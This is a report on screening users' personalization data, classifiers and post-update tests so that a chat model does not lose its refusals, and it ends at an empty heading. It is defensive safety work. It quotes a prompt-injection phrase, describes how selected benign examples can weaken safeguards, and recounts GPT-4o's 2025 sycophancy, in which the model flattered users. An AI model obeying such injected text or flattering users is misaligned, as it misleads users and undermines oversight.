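# Screening personalization data for loss of refusals: checking single items, whole datasets and the updated model

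## What a personalization update learns from, and where it can be checked

Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, which learn to produce text from large amounts of it. Their developers also train them to decline some requests. By default, everyone uses the same model. Personalization adapts the model's answers to one person, using their ratings, their choices and the documents they have supplied. Most of what people want from this is harmless, such as shorter answers or recipes that fit an allergy. But the adapted model can also become less willing to refuse harmful requests, sometimes even when no single piece of the user's data is objectionable. A provider can look for this problem in the data or in the adapted model's behavior, and the two checks find different things and have different drawbacks.

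### Feedback items and what they change

A feedback item is one piece of a user's personalization data. It may be a rating (thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer), a choice between two answers to the same request, an edit the user made to an answer, or a document, such as an old email that the user wants the model to imitate. An edit contains much more information than a thumbs-down because it includes both the text the user rejected and the text they wanted, while a thumbs-down doesn't show what the user disliked about the answer. A document contains no judgment of the model, but a model trained on it will still pick up its tone.

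A personalization update is anything the service learns from one user's feedback items that changes how the model responds to that user. It can be an adapter, a personal reward model or a stored profile.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights (the numbers that determine what a model outputs), trained for one user and added to the shared model. Microsoft, which lets business customers train their own versions of OpenAI's models, uses a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA leaves a large table of weights, W, unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin tables, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, training adjusts only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. An adapter that size is small enough that a provider could store one for each user.

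A personal reward model is a separate model that predicts which answers one user will prefer. It gives each answer a score r. Under the standard formula, the user prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The service can draft several answers and send the one with the highest score, or use the scores to train the main model.

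A stored profile, or memory, is text about the user that the service places alongside a new request to influence the answer. It does not change the model's weights. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the possible sources: past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and content from connected apps such as Gmail. The newer system described in OpenAI's *Dreaming*, announced in June 2026, runs in the background and condenses many conversations into one evolving summary. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* examined 12,112 memory entries from 766 users and found mostly mundane preferences and work context, with some medical details, login credentials and signs of financial distress.

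### From a click to a changed answer

Suppose a user about to clean a bathroom asks which household products are dangerous to mix. The model treats this as a request for how to make poison gas and refuses. The user clicks thumbs-down. The service now has a record of the request, the refusal, the rating and the user's account.

The service usually needs more than that to train an adapter. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way of learning from choices, uses a prompt with two answers, one preferred and one not, as Microsoft describes it. So the service has to pair the refusal with an answer the user accepted, perhaps one they got by rephrasing the question. Training then adjusts the adapter to make the accepted answer more probable relative to the refusal. The same adapter is used for every later answer to this user, so a refusal that the shared model would have given to a borderline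 request may become a little less likely.

With a personal reward model, the click lowers the predicted score of answers that resemble the refusal, so a refusal that used to score highest among the drafts may now come second. Memory responds to clicks less directly, and one thumbs-down may well leave it unchanged. But if the user also types "stop treating me like a child", the service might save a note that they want direct answers without warnings, and that note can then affect answers on subjects unrelated to bathrooms.

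The provider would like the lesson to be narrow: answer questions about cleaning products. Nothing in the click fixes how narrow it will be.

In one well-documented case, ratings changed the behavior of a shared model rather than one user's version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which then ran in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to the company's early diagnosis in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company finished the rollout on April 25 and began reversing it on April 28. A thumbs-down on a refusal can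 enter training by the same route, although sycophancy is different from a failure to refuse.

### What refusals are for, and why people dislike them

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) defines refusals as responses in which a system declines a request in order to maintain safety and ethical standards. For example, a model may refuse to give instructions for self-harm. A refusal can do more than decline the request. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes answers that withhold the harmful details, try to calm the situation and point toward help. It also notes that a request that seems ordinary on its own can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. So the text of a request is not always enough to decide whether the model should refuse it.

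A warranted refusal is one that the provider's policy calls for. Any other refusal is unwarranted, such as the one about cleaning products. Users have good reason to rate unwarranted refusals down, and some models produce many of them. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, cite a test on which Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct wrongly refused 56.77% of the questions it could have answered. That figure is extreme, and the test measured factual knowledge rather than safety.

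A user may also dislike a refusal because they wanted the harmful thing. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate the two motives by giving each request a backstory. For example, a person asking for classic jokes might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend people with. The 480 participants made 3,840 evaluations of answers that ranged from a flat refusal to full compliance. They liked full compliance best whichever backstory they had, and the motive made almost no difference. The next best was a general answer without usable details, which drew less than half the negative reaction of a flat refusal.

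The participants were playing a role, and the researchers had chosen requests that are ambiguous without the backstory, so it is still unclear how someone who really intends harm rates a refusal. But the result makes it hard to infer a motive from a thumbs-down.

Some of the dislike of refusals is unrelated to safety. Nahar and colleagues had 599 people each complete 18 interactions, which included correct answers, invented answers and, for most groups, refusals that amounted to "I'm unable to answer that question." Participants were most satisfied with the correct answers, then the invented ones, then the refusals, even though they rated the invented answers as less accurate. Explaining the refusal helped when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. Anyone checking personalization data should expect many ordinary users to give refusals low ratings.

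### Three places to look

Item screening runs a content classifier on each feedback item separately and removes or blocks what it flags. The classifier is a model that sorts text into categories such as violence or hate, and often assigns a severity level. It flags a document full of weapon instructions but misses the thumbs-down on the bathroom refusal, because the request, the refusal and the rating are all harmless. Screening takes one classifier run per item, which the service can do as items arrive, before any training. A less visible drawback is that when the classifier wrongly flags an item, the user loses data that the model could properly have learned from.

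A dataset-level check is a test computed from many feedback items together, such as how a user rates refusals overall. It can show, for example, that a user rated down 38 of 40 refusals, including nearly all the warranted ones, which no single item could reveal. The arithmetic takes little computation, but the labeling takes more work because a person or another model has to decide which answers were refusals and which of those were warranted. Six ratings from a user are too few to judge. The provider also has to keep the data together and compare it with other users' data, which is more intrusive than checking each item separately without keeping it.

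A post-update test compares the model's responses to a set of test requests before and after a personalization update. A natural measure is the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. The checker sees the model's actual answers rather than inferring them from the data. The updated model is tested with the adapter attached or, if the personalization uses memory, with the user's profile in place.

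Checking the updated model also takes the most computation, because the provider must first make the update, then generate and grade an answer to every test request. This adds little for a company that tunes one model. But a service with 10 million users and 200 test requests per user would need 2 billion answers for a single round, and a user's memory can change with every chat.

The test also covers only the behaviors someone thought to include. Before OpenAI's April 2025 update, offline evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update.

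### What Microsoft and OpenAI check

The most detailed public accounts of such checks come from two services that let developers fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on their own examples. This differs from consumer personalization because a developer's dataset is not one person's ratings and the resulting model may serve thousands of people, but the same order of steps applies to both.

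Microsoft introduced its checks in May 2024, when it opened GPT-4 to fine-tuning in public preview. Microsoft employee AliciaFrame (2024) gave two reasons for them in the post *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements*. One was bad actors, and the other was customers' own worry that tuning might unintentionally remove the model's built-in safeguards.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes one check before training and one after. Before training, the service automatically scans the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message that names the categories. After training, the service simulates conversations with the tuned model and looks for harmful output in the same four categories. If the rate of harmful output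 is too high, the customer cannot deploy the model and again learns which categories were at fault. Customers cannot change the thresholds, even if they have their own content filter settings, and they pay nothing for a job that fails either check. Microsoft keeps the verdict but does not store the training data for the evaluation. A customer who pauses a job can deploy the resulting version only after Microsoft finishes its safety evaluations.

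The data scan can stop legitimate work. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) describes a job that failed with 70 flags for violence. The flags may have been accurate, but the organization running the job needed those examples to build a classifier.

OpenAI puts more of its published detail into the test after training. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories:

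- advice that violates OpenAI's policies, instructions for illicit acts, and propaganda
- threatening harassment, hate, and threatening hate
- sensitive data and highly sensitive data
- self-harm instructions and expressions of self-harm intent
- sexual content, and sexual content involving minors
- violence

Each category has a pass threshold. If too many evaluated examples in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the developer which categories were responsible. OpenAI's *Safety checks* confirms that the company runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models. A tuned model that had started to help with shoplifting or fraud would fall under OpenAI's "illicit" category but under none of Microsoft's four.

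OpenAI also screens the training file. The forum post *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* includes an error message saying that a file contained "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies", which suggests that OpenAI counts the violating examples and tolerates some. Another forum post, *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, includes the log of one job, in which file validation took seven seconds and training took 47 minutes. The safety evaluation then ran for 41 minutes before its third attempt, and the job failed because of an internal error, not a violation. The test that crashed appears from its name to measure refusals directly.

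Training files can pass their check and still produce a model that fails its test. *This fine-tuned model was blocked due to its tendency to produce outputs* describes tuning GPT-4o on 1,000 examples without trouble, then running DPO on the same 1,000 answers along with 1,000 less preferred ones. The files passed, but OpenAI blocked the resulting model. The update may have done something that no single item showed, or the test may have raised a false alarm; nobody can tell which without the data. A false alarm can waste the money spent on training. *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?* complains that OpenAI flagged a model for harassment after $500 had been spent on it, although the training material contained no harassment.

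Neither company's description mentions a dataset-level check that would detect a consistent dislike of refusals. Both describe fixed thresholds rather than a comparison with the model before tuning, so a model could get noticeably worse and still pass.

OpenAI is also phasing out its fine-tuning service. It closed self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organizations that had not used it before, and on July 2 to those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers cannot create new jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. For GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions, that date is January 14, 2027.

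### What providers disclose about consumer personalization

For ordinary users' personalization the public record is much thinner, and it is mostly about memory.

Anthropic has described both an item check and some testing. When it extended memory to individual subscribers in October 2025, it said it had tested whether memory would reinforce harmful patterns or make Claude too accommodating, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025). Engadget's *Claude can now compartmentalize as part of a major memory upgrade* quoted Anthropic as saying that the tests had found responses that needed refinement and that it had adjusted how memory functions. Anthropic ran these tests on the feature before launch, which is different from testing each user's memory as it grows.

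Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes the item check in its account of a memory change, which the company's release notes date to August 25 (Anthropic, 2026). Claude does not save government ID numbers, criminal history, immigration status or anything that violates Anthropic's usage policy, and it tells the user when it declines to save something. A note that the user prefers direct answers without warnings violates no policy and would presumably be saved.

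OpenAI's help page on memory explains how to review, correct and delete what ChatGPT remembers, but does not mention any test of refusals. The company sets out three aims for evaluating its newer memory system, all concerned with usefulness: carrying useful context forward, following preferences and staying current.

OpenAI has published safety figures for its "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs that it keeps separate from personalization and uses only in rare, high-risk situations. In internal tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, OpenAI found that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. These tests measure whether past context makes the model more careful when it should be, but not whether a remembered preference makes it less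 careful.

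## Screening each item with a content classifier

A content classifier scores a piece of text for each kind of harm it covers. The service compares the scores with a threshold to decide what to do with the item. OpenAI's free moderation classifier for developers returns 13 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category, plus an overall verdict of flagged or not flagged. An angry old email that a user uploads as a style sample might score 0.02 for self-harm and 0.91 for harassment. With a threshold of 0.5, the service would flag the email for harassment.

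Some newer classifiers also take the policy as input. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes one that receives a text and a plain-language question about it, such as whether the text promotes violence. The model computes one number for "yes" and one for "no", and the score is e^yes / (e^yes + e^no). If the "yes" number is higher by 2, the score is 0.88, above the cutoff of 0.5. A provider with its own rules about what to refuse can write those rules into the question.

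A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) chose their threshold based on the rate of false alarms they would accept. They set it so that their classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, and then measured how well the classifier resisted attack. A provider screening personalization data could do the same with ordinary users' feedback items instead, since résumés and old emails don't look much like chats. It would have to repeat this from time to time. OpenAI, for example, plans to keep upgrading the model behind its classifier and warns that custom thresholds may need recalibration.

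### How often classifiers are wrong

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compared several classifiers on 1,100 harmful medical queries and 1,000 harmless clinical questions. Llama-Guard-3-1B, a small open model, blocked 1,085 of the harmful queries but also 74 of the harmless ones. OpenAI's classifier blocked 506 of the harmful queries, fewer than half, and only two of the harmless questions.

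Answers seem to be harder to judge than requests. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) tested their open classifier on 12,347 answers from six public test sets. It missed 19.5% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 14.3% of the safe ones. Across the sets, the share of harmful answers missed ranged from 6.4% to 30.1%, and the share of safe answers wrongly flagged ranged from zero to 27.0%. HaloGuard's average score still matched the best of the 17 open alternatives in the comparison. Wrong labels in the test sets also explain some of the error. The team blamed them for 19.4% of the 3,107 mistakes it reviewed from an earlier version.

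Public test sets contain many borderline cases, so they are harder to classify than ordinary traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a system screening a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic refused only 0.05% of harmless queries. But that system screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a much narrower task than screening for every kind of harm.

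Accuracy also depends on the category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives results as AUPRC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks harmful text above harmless text, where 1 is perfect. In OpenAI's September 2024 tests, the classifier scored 0.950 for sexual content and 0.875 for violence, but 0.747 for illicit advice, 0.673 for self-harm instructions and 0.637 for threatening harassment. Rare categories tend to get lower AUPRC even from an equally good classifier, so rarity may explain some of the gap. Still, a provider particularly wants refusals to hold for illicit advice and self-harm instructions.

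Error rates also vary widely by language. The multilingual version of HaloGuard missed 4.6% of harmful answers in English, 12.0% in Thai and 22.2% in Hindi, and its false positive rates in those languages were 4.7%, 10.0% and 12.8%. A Hindi speaker would therefore lose nearly three times as many harmless items as an English speaker, and more harmful ones would get through. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which introduces a classifier for Polish, found that multilingual alternatives wrongly flagged 16–17% of Polish prompts.

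Classifiers do worst on long documents. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 classifier setups on short harmful texts placed inside harmless Wikipedia text. As the total length grew from about 250 words to about 32,000, the share of harmful texts caught fell by 50 percentage points on average. WildGuard-7B's share fell from 86% to less than 0.1%, and that of the most robust setup, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B, fell from 84% to 69%.

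To test whether length itself was the cause, Chen and colleagues also filled the whole document with copies of the harmful text. The average then fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss comes from dilution. One remedy is to split a document into chunks and classify each one. A version of this method that adjusted its settings to the document's length improved the average result of six classifiers by 22%. But each chunk adds another chance of a false alarm. At a false positive rate of 1% per chunk, a harmless document split into 32 chunks has a 28% chance of at least one flag.

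### What to give the classifier

A classifier that reads only the answer doesn't see the request, and many answers are unclear without it. "Yes, mix the two and close the door" could be about bread dough or poison gas. Cunningham and colleagues replaced separate classifiers for requests and answers with one that reads both together. Human testers then found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt, but the checks took about 50% more computation.

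Classifiers identify harmful answers less accurately when they see only the request. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, collected 41,944 answers from seven models. About half of the requests were labeled malicious, but only 3.66% of the answers were harmful, mostly because the models had answered safely. The best classifier, a version of Llama Guard 3 that the team had trained further, reached an AUPRC of 0.885 with the request and the answer, but only 0.052 with the request alone, which is hardly better than guessing. That drop exaggerates the difference, since the classifier had been trained on requests and answers together. Four other classifiers scored 0.38 to 0.51 without the answer and 0.65 to 0.71 with it.

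A classifier given both the request and the answer may not use both. Lenin and colleagues built 332 pairs, each with a safe and a harmful answer to the same request. The first version of HaloGuard flagged the harmful answer and passed the safe one in only 13.9% of pairs. In nearly all the rest, it gave both answers the same verdict, so it was judging the request. Further training on matched pairs helped cut its false positives on the public tests by 38%.

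OpenAI warns that its classifier, like others, can flag a refusal that discusses harmful content. This mistake matters more for personalization than for ordinary moderation, because a provider that removes every flagged item will delete some warranted refusals that the user rated up, which would have taught the model to keep refusing. The provider can check for this before filtering by running the classifier on a few hundred of its own warranted refusals and counting the flags.

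Even a perfect reading of the request and the answer leaves out the rating, and the rating determines what the model learns. Take a request that the policy says to refuse:

| Model's answer | User's rating | Classifier given request and answer | What training on the item encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Thumbs-up | Passes it | Refusing |
| Refusal | Thumbs-down | Passes it | Refusing less |
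| Harmful compliance | Thumbs-up | Flags it | Complying |
| Harmful compliance | Thumbs-down | Flags it | Complying less |

The classifier gets two of the four wrong. It keeps the thumbs-down on a warranted refusal, and it removes a useful item, the thumbs-down on a harmful answer.

The same problem turns up in data that researchers use to make models safer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers in two public preference datasets. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe, because people had often rejected an answer for being unhelpful. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe, because the label marked only the safer of two answers. Kumar and colleagues kept only the pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one.

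*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) does something similar with risk scores. It discards a pair if the preferred answer is too risky, or if the rejected answer isn't riskier than the preferred one by a set margin. Neither method suits personalization without changes. A user who picks the shorter of two pasta recipes has chosen between two safe answers. Neither answer is riskier, so the filter would discard the pair, along with nearly everything else the user wanted the model to learn.

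A provider could keep rejecting items whose preferred answer is risky and add a narrower rule for refusals. The rule would flag an item when the policy calls for refusing the request, the model refused, and the user rated the refusal down or preferred an answer that complied. The user's rating is already recorded, and *Shieldstral* includes questions about whether an answer is a refusal. Judging whether the request should be refused is harder. HaloGuard 1.0, the companion classifier for requests, missed 9.5% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones on public tests.

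Such a rule would flag a thumbs-down on a refusal to explain how to build a bomb. It would correctly pass the bathroom item, although many acceptable items of that kind can together produce an unsafe update. A flag shouldn't be treated as an accusation, because a thumbs-down on a refusal is weak evidence of the user's motive.

### What item screening does well

Item screening works best when the harm is in the text itself. A style sample full of threats or a document with weapon instructions is objectionable whatever the user thinks of it, and can be recognized without looking at other items. This also applies to illegal material, though some of it needs a specialized tool. OpenAI tells developers never to send known child sexual abuse material to its general classifier, and offers approved organizations a separate classifier for images.

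Uploaded documents can also contain instructions aimed at the model, a problem known as prompt injection. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* gives the example "ignore the previous instructions and do this instead". If the service condenses a file containing such a line into a stored profile, the line might influence every later chat. None of OpenAI's 13 moderation categories covers prompt injection, so the provider needs a separate detector. That detector can't replace the content classifier either. Mishra and colleagues tested two injection detectors, without further training, on harmful answers. The detectors scored 0.076 and 0.357, while WildGuard, which is built to judge answers, scored 0.615.

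Screening also takes little compute, and it happens before any training. HaloGuard 2.0 can process about 2,700 tokens (words or parts of words) per second on one Nvidia H100 chip, so 200 items of 300 tokens each would take about 22 seconds. A provider can save compute by running a small classifier first and passing only some items to a larger one. In one system that Cunningham and colleagues built, only about 10% of traffic reached the larger classifier.

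Because the classifier judges each item separately, the provider can tell the developer which one caused a rejection. In the forum post *Fine-tuning blocked*, a developer describes a training file that OpenAI rejected as unsafe without naming an item, which left the developer with nothing specific to fix or dispute. The developer had run every entry through OpenAI's own moderation classifier with a threshold of 0.001 and found nothing, and the same file had trained on GPT-3.5 without difficulty. The rejection may have been a false positive, or OpenAI may have applied a stricter or different check.

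### Block, drop or count

A false positive rate that is small for one item can make a false flag likely over a user's whole history. Suppose the rate is 1% and an honest user has 200 items. The chance that the classifier passes all of them is 0.99^200, or 13%, so the user has an 87% chance of at least one flag and would get two on average. The chance of at least one flag is still 33% at the 0.2% rate that OpenAI's classifier achieved on clinical questions, and 10% at Anthropic's 0.05%. At Llama-Guard's 7.4%, practically every user would have a flag, and the average would be about 15.

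This calculation wrongly treats the errors as independent. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), on Anthropic's earlier system, reports false positive rates of 1.50% on a set of easier chemistry questions and 26.05% on an expert-level set. *Clio* (2024) found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés, security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* monsters. False alarms are therefore concentrated among particular users. If half of all users had a false positive rate of 0.1% and the other half 1.9%, the average would still be 1%, but only 58% of users would get a flag, including nearly all of those with the higher rate.

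The consequences of a flag depend on the rule for handling it. The table below compares three rules, assuming independent errors, a 1% false positive rate and a classifier that catches 80% of harmful items.

| Rule | User with 200 harmless items | User with 197 harmless items and 3 harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| Block the update on any flag | Blocked 87% of the time | Blocked 99.9% of the time |
| Drop each flagged item | Loses 2 items on average | 0.6 harmful items reach training on average |
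| Block the update at six flags | Blocked 1.6% of the time | Blocked 22% of the time; otherwise all 3 harmful items reach training |

Blocking personalization whenever the classifier flags an item is unworkable as a general rule because it would deny personalization to most honest users. It makes sense only for material so serious that one instance is enough, preferably after a person has confirmed the flag. Blocking only after a fixed number of flags spares most honest users, but it works poorly against a few very bad items and penalizes people with long histories. Using the share of items flagged would be fairer to people with long histories, but it would still block a chemist whose questions the classifier misreads a quarter of the time.

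*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) trained a model on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions and removed a user's feedback when too large a fraction of that user's ratings disagreed with the model's predictions. This is reasonable for a shared model, where an eccentric rater's feedback is mostly noise, but a user who personalizes a model wants it to learn their eccentric ratings.

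Dropping flagged items is the best default of the three. An honest user loses about 1% of their data, and the provider can still count flagged items and look more closely at accounts with many of them. But the remaining data may still be unsafe. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful answers, and used GPT-4o-mini to veto harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried vetoes based on a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point harm scale. They also tried using vetoed conversations as negative examples, which in personalization would train the model against the user's wishes whenever the classifier flagged a harmless item. Filtering often reduced harmful behavior, but no version was clearly best. In two of the four settings, the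 models still learned harmful behavior from borderline conversations that the filter passed.

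## Why acceptable items can add up to an unsafe update

Even a classifier that made no mistakes would let some unsafe updates through, because training can weaken a model's refusals even when no item in the data is harmful. The early evidence came from ordinary fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) recounts that Qi and colleagues found that training models on innocuous, general-purpose data partly removed their safeguards. Lyu and colleagues found that training Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model from Meta, on grade-school math also made it less safe. A lower classifier threshold would not have helped, since math problems are not even borderline harmful.

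Items that look acceptable one at a time can still produce an unsafe update, for three reasons. The warning sign may be in how a user's items relate to each other, so that no single item shows it. An item may change refusals because of how a particular model responds to training on it, regardless of what the item says. Or hundreds of items may each have a tiny effect in the same direction, and these effects add up.

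### What one item can tell a checker

Suppose a checker has one feedback item and wants to know whether it came from a dataset that lowers safety or from an ordinary one. The item helps only if it is more common in one kind of dataset than in the other. The likelihood ratio measures this:

P(item | harmful dataset) / P(item | ordinary dataset)

If one user in 1,000 has a harmful dataset, the odds that a given user's dataset is harmful are 1 to 999 before the check. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds afterward. A ratio of 20 raises the chance from 0.1% to about 2%, while a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

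If the ratio is 1 for every item, no rule that checks items one at a time can beat chance. Such a rule amounts to a list of items to flag. Each item on the list turns up equally often in ordinary and harmful datasets, so the list as a whole does too. A rule that flags 5% of items from ordinary datasets will also flag 5% of items from harmful ones. A larger classifier or a better-written policy makes no difference, because a single item gives no information about which kind of dataset it came from.

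For example, suppose every user in two groups has rated down ten refusals, and the refusals cover five topics, including medicines and locks. Users in the first group rate down only refusals about the topic they work with, so a nurse rates down those about medicines and a locksmith rates down those about locks. Users in the second group rate down refusals on all five topics equally often. If the five occupations are equally common in the first group, a thumbs-down from either group has a one-in-five chance of being about any given topic, so it's impossible to tell from one rating which group its user belongs to.

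Two ratings from the same user are already some evidence of which group the user belongs to, because they always concern the same topic in the first group and do so only 20% of the time in the second. The chance that all ten ratings from someone in the second group concern one topic, as a specialist's would, is about one in two million. Training on the second group's data also seems more likely to make the model refuse less in general, since no narrower rule fits that data. Real users are never this tidy, but the example shows how ten items together can form an obvious pattern that no single item contains.

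### Adding up weak signals

Real items usually carry a little information. A common measure of this information is the AUC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. Unlike AUPRC, the AUC doesn't depend on how rare the harmful cases are.

If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the averages differ by d standard deviations, the AUC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. When d is 0.1, the AUC for a single item is 0.53, barely better than the 0.5 that random guessing would give.

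Now average the scores of n independent items from the same user. The difference between the groups stays the same, but the spread of the average shrinks by a factor of √n, so the gap grows to d√n standard deviations:

| Items averaged | Gap in standard deviations | AUC | Detection rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.3% |
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 3.4% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.76 | 9.2% |
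| 400 | 2 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 1,600 | 4 | 0.998 | 95% |

With 400 items, a nearly useless score becomes a fairly good one, with an AUC of 0.92. But a provider willing to flag 1% of ordinary users would still miss almost two thirds of the harmful datasets (last column).

The assumption that items are independent is also optimistic, because one person's items tend to resemble each other. If the scores of any two items from the same user have a correlation of just 0.01, then 400 items provide only as much information as about 80 independent ones, and the AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.74. Collecting more items hardly helps after that, since even an unlimited number would not raise the AUC above 0.76. A provider should measure this correlation on real users before relying on the table.

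Averaging also doesn't help if the scores are distributed identically in both groups. In that case d is 0, and the average of a million independent items still has an AUC of 0.5. In the example of the nurse and the locksmith, both groups average two ratings about medicines per user. Only a joint feature of each user's ratings separates the groups, such as the number of different topics they cover.

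### How an unrelated item can affect a refusal

The discussion so far concerns what the data reveals. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) gives a simple approximation of how the data affects the model, based on an earlier method for tracing the influence of training examples.

Let θ stand for the model's weights and ℓ(z; θ) for its loss on an example z. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the example's answer. The gradient, ∇ℓ(z; θ), lists how quickly the loss changes as each weight changes. One training step on z moves the weights a small distance against the gradient, where η is the learning rate:

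θ′ = θ − η∇ℓ(z; θ)

The step also affects the loss on other examples. Take z to be a user's preference for a shorter recipe and z′ to be a harmful request together with an answer that complies. For a small step, the new loss on z′ is approximately the old loss plus the gradient of z′ times the change in the weights:

ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ ℓ(z′; θ) + ∇ℓ(z′; θ) · (θ′ − θ)

Putting the first equation into the second gives

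ℓ(z′; θ) − ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ η ∇ℓ(z; θ) · ∇ℓ(z′; θ)

The left side is how much the loss on the harmful answer falls. The right side is the learning rate times the inner product of the two gradients, which comes from multiplying them weight by weight and adding the results. Training on the recipe makes the harmful answer more likely if the inner product is positive and less likely if it is negative.

In a toy model with two weights, the recipe's gradient might be (3, 1) and the harmful answer's (1, −2). Their inner product is 3 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, a training step on the recipe lowers the loss on the harmful answer by 0.01, which makes that answer about 1% more probable, too small a change to notice. But if 400 items each had this effect and the gradients stayed the same, the loss would fall by 4 and the harmful answer would become about 55 times as probable.

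In practice, some items push one way and some the other, and most of this cancels out. Suppose the typical variation between items is 1 unit and the average push is 0.1 units. By the same arithmetic as in the table above, after 400 items the systematic part adds up to 40 units and the random part to about 20. An average push too small to see in one item can therefore determine the direction of the whole update.

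The recipe enters the formula only through its gradient, not its meaning, and the gradient also depends on the model's current weights. The same item can make one model more compliant and another less so, and a classifier that reads only the text cannot predict which effect the item will have.

### The 2024 experiment

He et al. tried this on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which complied with none of their 520 harmful requests before this training. Their main source of data was Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. They removed openly harmful entries and refusals by keyword, then used the model to rank the remaining examples by their similarity to known harmful ones. They trained the model on the top 100 and used GPT-3.5 to judge the results.

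Training on examples selected by comparing the model's internal state on each one gave a harmful-compliance rate of 71.0%, against 13.0% for 100 random examples. This was slightly higher than the 65.8% for 100 openly harmful examples. Selecting by gradients gave 66.5%. On a second dataset, Dolly, gradients produced a higher rate than internal states, 53.3% compared with 31.8%, while random examples gave 8.2%.

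The gradient ranking failed when He and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples only by similarity to harmful answers. The lowest-ranked examples did slightly more damage than the highest-ranked (53.1% against 46.6%). Subtracting each example's similarity to refusals of the same requests corrected the order, and the lowest-ranked 100 then gave just 3.8%. This makes sense because a training step can make both compliance and refusal more probable, so its effect depends on which gains more.

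Many of the damaging examples were lists or math questions. Even 100 randomly chosen Alpaca math examples led to a harmful-compliance rate of 56.3%. In a separate collection of math problems, the most and least risky sets of 100 left the model with similar math accuracy (21.0% and 19.2%) but harmful-compliance rates of 53.4% and 19.4%. A student who personalizes a model with homework might supply many problems of both the riskier and less risky kinds, and no sensible content policy would distinguish them. Someone could also assemble such damaging data on purpose, and item screening would be no better at catching it.

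The similarities were tiny. On a scale from −1 to 1, the similarity to the harmful examples was 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for the math problems and about −0.04 for random examples. The formula implies that training on random examples should make harmful answers slightly less likely, but the harmful-compliance rate rose from zero to 13.0%. So the formula helps rank examples but leaves out part of the cause of the increase.

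### What happened on newer models

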